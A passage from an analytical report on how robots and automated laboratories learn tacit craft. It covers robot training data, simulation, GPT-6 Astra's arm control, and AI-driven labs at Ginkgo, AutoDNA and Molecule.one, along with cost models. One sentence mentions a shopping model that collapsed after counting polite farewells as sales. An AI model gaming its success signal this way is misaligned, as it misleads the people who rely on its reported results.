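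Dyna Robotics (2026) claims to have taught robots physical skills mainly from video of people. In August, the company announced DYNA-2, which it had trained on more than a million hours of first-person video of people doing tasks. At this stage, the model learns to predict both the next frame and the next action without any robot data. Dyna then trains it further on recordings from a particular robot, usually for a few hours. In one case, 13 minutes of data was enough for a pair of five-fingered hands to twist open a bottle cap.

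According to Dyna, adding more human video raised success on precise manufacturing tasks from 20% to 80–90%, with the later robot data unchanged. At a customer's site, DYNA-2 had a pass rate of 87%, compared with 46% for the previous model.

These figures come from the company's own press release, which omits the number of trials and the names of the manufacturing tasks. The comparison at the customer's site is weak evidence about the effect of video, because the two models also differ in design. The manufacturing result is more informative, provided that only the amount of video changed. An outside group could check it by comparing versions of the model trained on different amounts of video, using tasks that Dyna had not chosen.

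A million hours is about 114 years of continuous video, or roughly a thousandth of Goldberg's 100,000 years. If Dyna's figures are accurate, robots may need far less data than his comparison suggests, at least when they also get a few hours of robot data for each new job.

### Practice in simulation

A simulated robot can practise much faster than a physical one, and it breaks nothing when it falls. The company Figure used reinforcement learning to train a digital copy of its humanoid robot to walk over millions of attempts. Figure says this produced years of simulated experience within a few hours. A physical robot could then walk using the same model. A model from Skild, trained for the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation, could control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawn its legs in half.

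Walking is well suited to training in simulation. Software can measure at every moment whether the robot is upright and moving forward, so the robot gets frequent feedback. Engineers know the shape and weight of its body accurately, and they can vary the simulated ground to prepare it for unfamiliar surfaces. The robot can also often correct a small slip with its next step.

Handling objects is harder to simulate. Goldberg cites changing contacts between surfaces, slight bending of materials, and friction that depends on microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

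A simple calculation shows how much friction can matter. Suppose two fingers press on opposite sides of an object of weight W, each with force N. Friction can hold the object up only if

N ≥ W / (2μ)

where μ is the coefficient of friction, a number that is lower for slippery surfaces. For an object weighing 5 newtons (about half a kilogram), each finger must press with at least 5 newtons if μ is 0.5. A robot might therefore learn in simulation that 6 newtons is enough. If the real value of μ is 0.3, it needs 8.3 newtons and will drop the object.

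Developers can reduce this sim-to-real gap by varying the friction during practice. A robot that trains with values of μ from 0.3 to 0.7 can learn to press with at least 8.3 newtons every time, without knowing the exact friction. But that much force might crush a potato chip, which the robot has to hold just firmly enough not to drop.

Inserting a plug is hard to simulate accurately enough because the gap around it may be smaller than the simulator's errors. Cloth is also hard to simulate because it can bend almost anywhere, and every fold changes where it touches itself and the robot.

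In *MolmoB0T* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI tested how well robots could learn from varied simulation. The researchers generated 5,704 hours of simulated movements in 94,200 environments, according to Understanding AI. They varied the lighting, surfaces, friction and camera positions, among other things. A program given the position of every object planned each movement, and the policy learned to imitate these movements from camera images rather than by trial and error.

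The resulting policy had no training on physical robots, yet it succeeded in 79.2% of 120 physical trials of picking up and moving objects. π0.5, a policy trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded in 39.2%.

This is good evidence that simulation can replace demonstrations for simple work at a table, but weaker evidence that simulated data is better than real data. A model with the design of π0.5's predecessor scored only 46.5% when trained on the simulated data, so much of the difference between 39.2% and 79.2% seems to come from the new model's design.

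Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the project, told Understanding AI that the team had bet on variety to overcome the sim-to-real gap. The team's own test results were mixed. More simulated demonstrations made a physical robot better at picking things up, but adding more kinds of object soon stopped helping, and adding more environments made little difference. The team ran only 30 physical trials for each version.

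A separate policy for opening doors succeeded 77.7% of the time in simulation but opened a real door in two of nine trials, partly because of hardware faults.

The study left out insertion, cloth, rope, food, liquids and loose grains because simulators don't yet model them accurately enough. So its results support simulation where the simulated physics is already good, but most jobs in a kitchen or a factory involve something the study left out. Pathak thinks that enough variety in simulation will let robots adapt to the real world, but most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic.

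### General models that control a robot

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, can control a robot arm without further training. In *Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), it controlled a two-armed robot with grippers and three cameras. At each step, Astra used the camera images and the arms' positions to choose one movement, such as moving the left gripper to a given point. Ordinary control software then moved the joints.

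The researchers built LEXP, a form of agent memory for physical work, to help Astra learn from experience without changing its weights. One part of the system divides the job into steps and checks progress. Another compares each movement with its result and writes lessons, noting when each one applies and what evidence supports it. It then uses relevant lessons to advise Astra before the next movement.

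Zeng and colleagues compared LEXP with Astra alone, which kept no record of its previous actions, and with a version that simply kept a history of recent actions and results. Each version attempted 12 tasks three times, with up to 100 decisions per attempt:

| Task | No memory | History only | LEXP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a ping-pong ball | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Pick up a cable tie | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
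| Pick up a key | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Pick up a hex key | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Stand up a bottle | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Grasp a soft toy beyond direct reach | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Move bread with tongs | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Pick up a potato chip intact | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Sweep up rubbish | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Fold a towel | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
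| Sort rubbish and toiletries | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Find the right drawer | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| All tasks | 2 of 36 (5.6%) | 19 of 36 (52.8%) | 23 of 36 (63.9%) |

Most of the improvement came from letting Astra remember what it had just tried. LEXP's further gain was four trials out of 36, which could easily be chance. The evidence for stored lessons is a little better on three of the longer tasks, where LEXP succeeded seven times out of nine with them and three times without. In one sequence, Astra took 333 seconds to start moving the tongs so that a camera could see their tips. In the next two attempts, it took less than 90 seconds to move a spare camera for a clear view.

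Success also depended heavily on the underlying model. With the same kind of history, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 succeeded in 11 of 36 trials and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

Experience in simulation can help a general model too. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), Astra had to press a lift button with a robot arm. Giving it records of its successes in simulation cut the average time on the physical robot by 49.9%. The test included only 12 physical trials, and pressing a button requires little dexterity.

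Astra relies on conventional software for part of the skill. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), it succeeded in only 20% of attempts when it set the robot's joints directly, and did much better when it named a point in space and left the motion to a controller. Polanyi's cyclist has to choose where to go and control his body at the same time, while Astra can choose where to go and leave the joints to well-understood control software.

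Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, found that Astra took 7.8 minutes per attempt on one set of simulated household tasks, about nine times as long as specialised policies. An attempt typically used about a million tokens. On physical robots, its overall success rate was 40% on tasks it had not practised. It could reliably pick things up and put them down, but it failed every attempt at some tasks that left little room for error.

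In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations helped Astra only when they included a record of the robot's movements. Astra succeeded in 64% of attempts with no demonstration, and in the same share when shown still frames from a video of the task. Adding the movement record to the frames raised this to 82%, and adding written steps as well raised it to 86%. This fits Goldberg's complaint that video lacks motion commands, although showing a model a few frames is very different from training it on a million hours of video.

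Astra's ability may also come partly from earlier physical data. Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that OpenAI trained it partly on first-person video of people and recordings of teleoperated robots. If so, its success doesn't show that a model can learn to handle objects from text and ordinary images alone, but it would still show that a robot's owner can get some useful skill without collecting new data for each task.

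### Testing the argument from touch

Zeng and colleagues list no touch sensor among their robot's equipment, yet with LEXP it picked up a key and moved bread with tongs in all three attempts. It could often use sight in place of touch. One stored lesson was to check that the bread moved along with the tongs. A person would feel a loose grip at once, while Astra can notice it in the next set of images and try again. A camera can therefore give a robot some of the information that people get from touch, but more slowly.

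The failures are harder to interpret. Sweeping and towel folding, which both require two arms to work together, failed in every attempt. A lack of touch is unlikely to fully explain the towel failures, since the colleague whom Brooks quotes says robots can learn to fold towels from demonstrations without a sense of touch. Touch seems more relevant to the potato chip, which LEXP lifted intact in one of three attempts, but that is too few attempts to show much.

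Zhou and colleagues tested touch more directly. They gave Astra five simulated tasks in which contact matters, such as inserting an HDMI plug, and changed only what it could sense. Each version had 100 attempts:

| What Astra could sense | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cameras only | 14% |
| Touch only | 16% |
| Cameras and images from touch sensors | 30% |
| Cameras and force readings in words and numbers | 50% |
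| Cameras and both kinds of touch data | 48% |

Astra could detect from the force readings when something was in the way. If the vertical force rose while Astra was inserting the plug, it could back off, correct the position and try again.

Brooks was therefore right that touch matters a great deal for some tasks. But readings of force in three directions, far cruder than a human hand's sense of touch, more than tripled the success rate. Astra could also use the readings without practising the tasks, perhaps because it had already learned from text what a rising force means when a plug is stuck. This is evidence against the idea that a machine needs long physical practice to acquire a sense of contact, though the evidence is limited because the contact was simulated and half the attempts still failed.

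Robots with fingers are harder for general models to control. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated household tasks with a humanoid's jointed hands, Astra succeeded in 19% of trials, compared with a reported 60.5% for the best specialised policy. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the specialised policies did better because they had learned from demonstrations with those hands. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by a team at the robotics company Galbot, also found that Astra struggled to coordinate finger contacts when it controlled a hand directly. On another set of hand tasks, Astra shared control with a learned policy and succeeded in five of ten trials.

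Astra is too slow and unreliable for most paid work, but it may help start reinforcement learning, because it can often produce the first few successes that the method needs, even on a task nobody has demonstrated. A company could use those successes to train a faster policy, then improve that policy through practice across a fleet of robots. Neither Zeng's team nor Zhou's tried this. It would not yet help with jobs such as folding a towel, which Astra never did successfully.

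## Whether automated laboratories can learn experimental craft

When robots pack phones or fold shirts, success is usually visible, but the result of a laboratory experiment is often a drop of clear liquid that looks the same whether or not the experiment worked. Experimenters therefore need judgement as well as manual skill, and much of that judgement is tacit.

Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* describes Grace Chahyadinata, a graduate student at Harvard who has implanted tiny lenses in the brains of mice hundreds of times. She finds the right spot from a landmark on the skull, but skulls vary slightly, so she adjusts by look and feel. "Sometimes you just see it," she said, and she struggled to explain how to make the adjustment when she was training an undergraduate.

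### How far advice goes at the bench

A beginner can now ask a language model for help at every step of an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much this helps. The trial took place in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, each person worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 people, chosen at random, could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could not use language models. Neither group received any laboratory training except in safety.

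The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with language models completed them (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and because so few people finished, the trial could have missed quite a large effect in either direction.

The group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no benefit. People with language models did tend to get further before they failed.

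Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single language model. Perhaps this is because videos show how to hold and move things, which written advice mostly leaves out. Models of that generation had outscored experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, but their ability to answer such questions clearly did not ensure that a beginner would succeed with their help.

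The models in the trial are now old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models, which may be much better advisers. The trial also measured what people could do with a machine's advice. A machine that runs the experiments itself gets a complete record of what it did and what happened, which no participant could fully pass on to a language model.

### The loop

Most automated laboratories that use AI to choose experiments repeat the same cycle:

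1. A model proposes a batch of experiments, using earlier results if there are any.
2. Software checks that the equipment can carry them out, for example that the liquids will fit in the container.
3. Other software turns the design into instructions for each machine.
4. Robots measure out the ingredients, move the samples and keep them at the right temperature.
5. An instrument measures the result, and the software returns it to the model.
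6. The model looks for patterns and proposes the next batch.

This cycle is good at finding better settings, such as how much of each ingredient to use. The machines can already vary the settings, and somebody has already provided a way to measure the result.

Experimenters need craft when those arrangements break down or don't exist yet. A good experimenter notices that a sample has gone cloudy and leaves it out before it distorts the average. If a machine stops halfway through, they work out which samples they can still save. When no available test measures what they want to know, they develop a new test, or assay, and learn what makes it give false readings. A laboratory can complete thousands of cycles without its machines doing any of this, as long as people do it.

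### Thirty-six thousand mixtures

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 choose experiments in Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the results in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The task was to make a protein cheaply without living cells. GPT-5 chose mixtures of salts, sugars and other chemicals to combine with an extract from broken-open bacteria and DNA that encodes the protein.

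The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure its amount by its brightness. Each plate had 384 wells, which held 78 mixtures in four copies each, plus control samples and known amounts of the protein for comparison. The reactions usually ran for 20 hours. GPT-5 designed the first batch from its general knowledge alone and later batches from the results. Over six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures, 29,527 of them in the six main rounds.

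The best mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, a fall of 40%. The cost per gram is

cost per litre / grams per litre

The earlier recipe cost $1,676 a litre and produced about 2.4 grams of protein per litre. The new one produced 3.04 grams per litre at an implied cost of about $1,283, so each litre cost 23% less and contained 27% more protein.

Smith and colleagues also report that the cost of chemicals other than extract and DNA fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. If those figures refer to the same two recipes, these chemicals account for only about a sixth of the saving per litre, and the rest came from using less extract and DNA. The six best mixtures all contained the same reduced amounts of extract and DNA, which the laboratory's standard procedure had fixed, so GPT-5 probably didn't discover this saving. It contributed by finding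 combinations of the other ingredients that gave a high yield.

Another weakness of the comparison is that Smith and colleagues took the record from a different laboratory's published figures and didn't make the old recipe themselves, so part of the improvement may come from differences between the laboratories. Michael Jewett of Stanford, whose group held the record, nonetheless told Scientific American, "Honestly, it's a pretty big deal."

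### What the people at Ginkgo did

Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared and loaded the materials, and bought new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. Before it had seen the record-holding recipe, GPT-5 suggested several ingredients that had been important to that recipe's low cost.

The staff also solved a problem with preparing and dispensing the solutions. GPT-5 noted in early entries of its laboratory notebook that copies of the same mixture gave very different results. In some cases the standard deviation was more than 40% of the average. Some solutions were too concentrated for the dispenser to measure accurately, and others were forming solids. The staff tested alternatives by hand, diluted some solutions and reformulated others. The typical standard deviation then fell to 17% of the average.

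That repair greatly increased what the laboratory could learn. With four copies of each mixture, a spread of 40% gives a standard error, when comparing two mixtures, of about

40% × √2 / √4 ≈ 28%

At a spread of 17%, the error is about 12%. A mixture that was really 25% better would have been hard to identify before the repair and fairly easy afterwards. Without the repair, the laboratory would have needed about 5.5 times as many copies of each mixture for the same precision, since (40/17)² ≈ 5.5.

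GPT-5 showed part of an experimenter's craft by recognising an unreliable measurement, but people found out what was wrong with the liquids and fixed it.

After the third round, the staff also improved the extract and changed the DNA. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, tools for analysing data, more detailed records of each experiment, and the paper describing the previous best result. Results in the fourth round were much better, but so much had changed at once that no one can say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's accumulated experience.

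The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams a litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates that the robots had used to find it. Smith and colleagues think this is probably because oxygen reaches the liquid more easily in the tubes, an effect other researchers had already noticed. People filled those tubes by hand, so the 40% saving comes from a final test outside the automated loop. GPT-5 could vary the ingredients but not the container. If nobody had known about oxygen, the loop could have kept improving recipes for plates indefinitely without discovering that tubes yielded about ten times as much. The laser builders could likewise have kept adjusting their circuits with the capacitor still on the bench.

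Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had serious flaws that the software check missed. In one, GPT-5 tried to put too much liquid in the wells, and people then changed the check so that this could not happen again. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars, and no protein formed.

The recipes may not suit other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on twelve others. A standard laboratory test detected only six of them, and a more sensitive test detected three more. An experienced biochemist would expect some proteins to need different conditions, and might have a good idea which ones. The study didn't test whether GPT-5 had learned anything of that kind from its 36,000 mixtures.

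### A laboratory built around AI agents

A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has given AI agents more of the work than they had at Ginkgo, where people wrote the robots' instructions. The preprint *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first described the group's system, AutoDNA, and Nature published a later version of the paper on 4 November 2026. One agent searches the literature, while others choose the chemicals, plan the procedure, write the code that runs the machines and analyse the results.

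In the longest test, AutoDNA converted digital data into a sequence of DNA's four chemical letters, made and stored the DNA, then read the sequence and reconstructed the data without errors. This took 11,382 machine operations on more than 20 types of equipment, according to 中村 (2026) in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, a Japanese article about the work.

That took impressive coordination, since a mistimed step anywhere in the sequence could have ruined the rest. Some operations could still have gone imperfectly, because DNA storage normally uses many copies of each strand and some redundant information, so that software can recover a file even when part of the DNA is damaged.

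Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) summarises the other tests. AutoDNA made DNA with enzymes as efficiently as an expert-optimised procedure, and completed several procedures 3.2 times faster by running them in parallel. It also detected a cancer mutation that a clinic had already found. Each test had a known answer or an established standard, which is a sensible way to check a new laboratory but doesn't show how the system would handle puzzling results from a new assay.

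According to IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置*, a Chinese report, AutoDNA's engineers presented each instrument to the agents as a set of "atomic services", each with a plain-language description of what the machine can do and a standard way to call it from code. The agents can then combine services without knowing how one manufacturer's machine differs from another's. They check and correct their own code, while separate software tracks what each instrument is doing and schedules the work. The hardware positions things to within micrometres.

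A technician who has used the same machine for ten years knows its quirks. AutoDNA's engineers have tried to build a laboratory where such quirks don't matter, and they deal with any that still do before the agents start. So the agents may have learned very little of what the technician knows, even though they get the same results.

People still restock chemicals and other supplies and maintain the machines. Much of the remaining craft may be in maintenance, because somebody has to notice that a pump sounds wrong or that a new batch of enzyme is weaker than the last. 中村 adds that the system has carried out particular experiments on equipment prepared for them, which is far from being able to do any kind of research.

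### An incompatibility that nobody foresaw

In October 2026, the chemistry company Molecule.one worked with Google to look for a new chemical reaction. They combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon model with Maria, Molecule.one's AI platform, which is connected to a robotic laboratory. They wanted to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks of drugs by a bond between carbon atoms, all in a single container to save money.

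The work began on 2 October, according to РБК-Україна, a Ukrainian news outlet. Within three days the AI system had an idea for the reaction. On 12 October it drew up a plan for 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists checked and adjusted the plan. The robots then ran the experiments, but the expected reaction did not happen.

UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that nearly all 384 experiments contained two incompatible ingredients. Neither the chemists nor the AI system had foreseen this, and the chemists discovered it only through further checks. One experiment happened to leave out one of the two ingredients, and it worked.

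The chemists, Gemini and Maria then planned a new series with a different ingredient and other changes. The reaction succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts. In the last series, six of seven single-container reactions worked. By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* gives the total time as 31 days.

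Only an experiment could have supplied this knowledge. Nothing they had read had warned anyone involved, and Molecule.one had plenty of past data. A year earlier, the company reported in *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025) that it had run more than 200,000 small-scale reactions in the previous twelve months. But incompatibilities depend on which substances meet, and there are far too many pairs to test in advance.

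The failure also shows a weakness of running many experiments at once. Almost all of the 384 experiments used the same bad pair, so together they revealed little more about the cause than a handful would have. If the plan had replaced each common ingredient in a different tenth of the experiments, about 77 would not have contained the bad pair, and the cause might have been obvious from the results. Copies of one AI system that all make the same assumption would waste their experience in the same way. Human laboratories can also share an assumption, but the TEA laser groups at least differed in unplanned ways.

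It isn't clear whether an AI system could have diagnosed the fault alone. The chemists found it, but the single success was a strong clue, and a program could easily have followed it up. The AI also made mistakes interpreting the papers it cited, and the researchers think it's too early to give such systems full control of experiments.

An earlier project shows that results from tiny automated reactions can carry over to ordinary bench work. In June, Molecule.one and OpenAI reported improving a reaction that drug chemists often use. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant, and Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand for 14 pairs of starting materials, and 11 gave more product with the oxidant.

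The chemists could do that because they already knew how to run the reaction. The system contributed a better setting, which can be written down in one sentence. OpenAI says people also chose which proposals to test, made limited corrections to the plans and helped with basic laboratory operations.

### Mistakes that the software cannot see

Getting a robot to carry out a requested experiment can be difficult even when the aim isn't to discover anything. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, built AutoLabs to turn a scientist's description of an experiment into instructions for a workstation called Big Kahuna. They tested it on five experiments, from preparing a simple calibration sample to running a timed synthesis on several plates. According to R&D World, the robot carried out two of the five in full. For four of the five, the final version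 of AutoLabs always produced instructions that the workstation could load, though such instructions can still describe the wrong experiment.

AutoLabs checks its own instructions before sending them to the robot. A language model goes through a list of possible errors, such as inconsistent units or missing delays, and can repeat the check several times. This catches mistakes in the text of a procedure but not physical faults such as a blocked needle, because the check ends before the robot starts.

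An expert who worked with AutoLabs improved its results considerably but still missed some errors. One procedure lacked a command to stir, and another had an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. When users without expertise answered the system's questions, the results were less accurate than when it ran without their input. So human input helps only when the person already has the knowledge that the system lacks.

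AutoLabs doesn't yet learn from its runs, though the researchers plan to add memory so that it can (PNNL, 2026). Until then, it may repeat a mistake that somebody has already corrected. AutoLabs is also a modest system tested on one workstation, so its results are a poor guide to what the strongest current models could do with the same robot.

An earlier case at Berkeley's A-Lab involved a different kind of mistake. There, robots make new solid materials, and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. In 2023, the lab's researchers announced in Nature that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. They later corrected the paper after outside researchers raised questions about the materials, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*.

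Identifying a powder is harder than measuring a green glow. Laboratories commonly shine X-rays at the sample and compare the pattern with the one they expect from the target compound. Two compounds can have very similar patterns, especially if they contain the same elements in slightly different arrangements. Software that tests only how well the pattern fits the target may report a success when the sample is a compound chemists already know how to make. An experienced crystallographer might distrust the fit because of a small extra peak, or because the target compound seems chemically unlikely.

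Such errors are particularly harmful in a loop. If the laboratory records a failure as a success, its next experiments will build on the mistake, and running faster will only produce more of those experiments. Kongsilp's shopping model collapsed for a similar reason, after counting polite farewells as sales. Ginkgo's loop was better protected because the glow measured the desired protein fairly directly and every plate included known amounts of it. People had chosen that protein and assay before GPT-5 designed anything.

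No model can tell two materials apart if its instrument gives the same reading for both. An experimenter would then look for a second kind of measurement. An automated laboratory can do the same only if it has the equipment and its model can identify when the measurement is needed. This limit remains even though current models may be much better at interpreting X-ray patterns than those available when the A-Lab dispute began three years ago.

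### Acquiring craft or designing it away

A machine that does a skilled experimenter's job may have learned the craft, or engineers may have changed the job so that it no longer requires that craft.

Engineers have long redesigned laboratory work so that machines don't need a technician's manual skill. In 1957 the AutoAnalyzer began testing blood samples by sending them through a tube, separated by air bubbles, so that one technician could run 60 tests an hour. It used no flasks, so it did not have to learn how a technician handles them. Ginkgo's laboratory and AutoDNA follow the same principle. They use standard plates and precise dispensing machines, so no robot has to learn how a good technician holds a pipette.

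Automating a procedure still takes someone with tacit knowledge, but they need it during setup rather than in every run. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* describes six levels of laboratory autonomy. At the level just above manual work, a scientist programs the machines for one procedure and then has to debug it on the robots. Debugging turns what an experienced person can sense about a procedure into fixed volumes, waiting times and checks. Collins would call this making tacit knowledge explicit. The result is easy to copy, so a second laboratory with identical equipment could use it on its first day.

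The evidence so far mostly fits this reading. Ginkgo's staff stabilised the liquids, AutoDNA's engineers hid the differences between instruments, and chemists traced Molecule.one's failed reactions to a bad pair of ingredients. The AI systems chose settings, often very well, and did a few things that count as craft, as when GPT-5 questioned its own measurements. But none of these studies shows a system getting better at rescuing experiments as it gained experience.

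This may change fairly soon, because agents are becoming able to do the engineers' work. AutoDNA's agents already write and correct the code that Ginkgo's staff wrote by hand. If agents could also debug a new procedure on real equipment, they would be learning the craft needed to make the procedure run without it. Researchers could test this by giving a laboratory ten assays that nobody had automated before, one after another, and recording how many hours of human help each took before it gave reliable results. If the later assays needed much less help than the earlier ones, and a copy of the system without the earlier records needed as much help on the later assays as the original had on the first ones, the laboratory would have learned something that deserves to be called craft.

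The risk of misuse also depends on which reading is right. Most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed even with expert-level advice, so the difficulty of bench work still offers some protection. That protection disappears for any procedure that a laboratory will carry out on request, because the customer doesn't need bench skills. Laboratories that sell automated experiments therefore have to check what people order.

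Removing the need for craft has so far been practical in only part of science. According to the magazine Nautilus, scientists use an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of instrument, and only a few hundred have automated versions. Cost is one obstacle. Michelle Lee, who runs the laboratory robotics company Medra AI, told the magazine that an automated centrifuge costs $80,000, compared with $2,000 for an ordinary one. Powders and awkward mixtures are also harder for machines to handle than the thin liquids used in most automated biology.

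Lee's company takes the opposite approach. It wants general-purpose robots to use the instruments laboratories already have, and scientists to train them as they would a new assistant. A scientist might stop the robot and tell it to push the pipette in deeper or touch the tip to the wall of the tube first. If the robot remembered the correction and could apply it to a different tube, it would be acquiring craft much as a student does. Lee has a commercial interest in this working, and Nautilus reports no results showing how well it works.

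Some experiments leave a robot little choice but to adapt, because living mice can't be standardised. A robot that took over Chahyadinata's operation would have to judge each skull as she does and respond to touch. Goldberg told Nautilus that researchers are "not even close" to reproducing human dexterity. Lee thinks it will take five to ten years.

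## How long the learning takes and what it costs

Forecasts like Lee's five to ten years seldom include calculations. A simple calculation can at least show whether more copies of an AI system, faster results or more money would shorten the delay. This report uses its own untested model, which gives a minimum time rather than a forecast.

Part of the time goes on waiting for results:

wait = rounds that must run in sequence × latency

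The trials themselves also take time:

workload = total trials / trials per day across all copies

Learning takes at least as long as the work or the wait, whichever is longer. Ten times as many copies of the system can do the work in a tenth of the time, but the wait stays the same. Once the work takes less time than the wait, adding more copies saves no time.

The cost is

trials × price of a trial + labelling + resetting + equipment + damage from errors

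The model assumes that the number of trials and rounds a task needs is known in advance, but people usually find this out only afterwards. It also assumes that practice helps, which was not true of the smallest fleets in the phone-packing study.

### What practice costs at present

Public prices are patchy, and many come from companies with data or robots to sell.

Video of people doing chores is the cheapest to record. A medical student in Nigeria earns $15 an hour for it, according to The Insider's *Работники из Нигерии и Индии снимают себя за домашними делами*. Jacobs reports in *Gig workers are getting paid to film their daily chores* that the rate in Los Angeles is about $80 for two hours of usable video. Preparing the footage for training can cost much more than filming it. An unnamed expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* put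 preparation at 500 to 700 yuan an hour (roughly $70 to $100) and filming at about 100 yuan.

Remote control needs a robot and a trained operator. American job adverts offer operators $22 to $35 an hour, according to the website Live in the Future, and a supplier's guide, *How Much Does Robot Data Collection Cost in 2026?*, gives $25 to $50. The guide puts the labour for 500 demonstrations at $800 to $1,200, or about $2 each, including supervision and the 20–30% of recordings that are unusable. Customers may pay far more for the finished data. *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Encord, a San Francisco company, charges up to $1,000 an hour for training data. One of its operators can spend eight hours a day making a robot pour coffee, and the customer also pays for the time he spends emptying the mug back into the pot by hand after each cup.

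The robot often costs less than the person. *Why Cost Tracking Matters*, from the same supplier as the guide, spreads the price of a $50,000 arm over three years, which comes to about $45 a day, or under $6 an hour if the arm works eight hours a day. On the same basis, an $8,000 arm would cost about $1 an hour. These figures leave out repairs and floor space.

Automated laboratories sell experiments by the sample. Ginkgo Cloud Lab lists prices from $39, for a basic test of whether a protein forms, to $199, with results in five days to three weeks. For one kind of measurement, it charges $799 to set up the method for a new molecule, which takes two to three weeks, and then $44 per sample. The difference between the setup fee and the price per sample gives a rough idea of what experimental craft costs when people supply it once, during setup.

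How much data a robot needs matters even more than the hourly price. Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, reports that the data company Micro1 receives more than 160,000 hours of chore videos a month. Its head of robotics data thinks robots probably need billions of hours. At the present rate, a single billion would take

1,000,000,000 / 160,000 = 6,250 months

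or about 520 years. But Dyna Robotics says it trained DYNA-2 on little more than a million hours of human video, which Micro1 could supply in about six months. Micro1 sells data, so it has a reason to favour the high estimate.

### A software agent with automatic tests

Suppose a coding agent needs 100,000 attempts to learn a company's software, in 50 rounds of 2,000. An attempt and its tests take ten minutes, and updating the model takes another 20. If 2,000 copies each make one attempt a round, the wait is

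50 × 0.5 hours = 25 hours

The workload is only about eight hours, so doubling the number of copies would save nothing. With 100 copies, it would be about seven days, and adding more would help a lot.

How long the learning takes depends most on how long each result takes to arrive. Fifty rounds would take more than ten days if the agent learned from users' reactions in a five-hour cycle, as Cursor's Composer does, but 25 years if each result took six months.

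The cost depends mainly on whether programmers or automatic tests check the work. At an assumed 50 cents of computing per attempt, 100,000 practice attempts cost $50,000. Paying a programmer $60 an hour to spend five minutes on each attempt would add $500,000. Good automatic tests would therefore save this company much more than cheaper computing would.

### Ninety-six robots for a day

The phone-packing run in *Learning from Fleet Experience* took 660 robot-hours for its 9,834 attempts. The fleet did this in about seven hours, not counting lunch. One robot would have needed

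660 / 24 = 27.5 days

of nonstop work, or 96 days of the same length as the fleet's.

The workload seems to have determined how long the learning took here. The software sent out a new policy every 500 training steps and was scheduled to run for 10,000, which would make about 20 rounds. A robot typically took about four minutes to finish an attempt and be ready for the next. Twenty such cycles take only about 80 minutes, plus the computing time for training, so a larger fleet could probably have finished sooner.

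Faster resets would have helped too. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were doing the job at any moment, while the others were mostly waiting for a reset or out of action. Without pauses, the fleet could have made the same number of attempts in under five hours.

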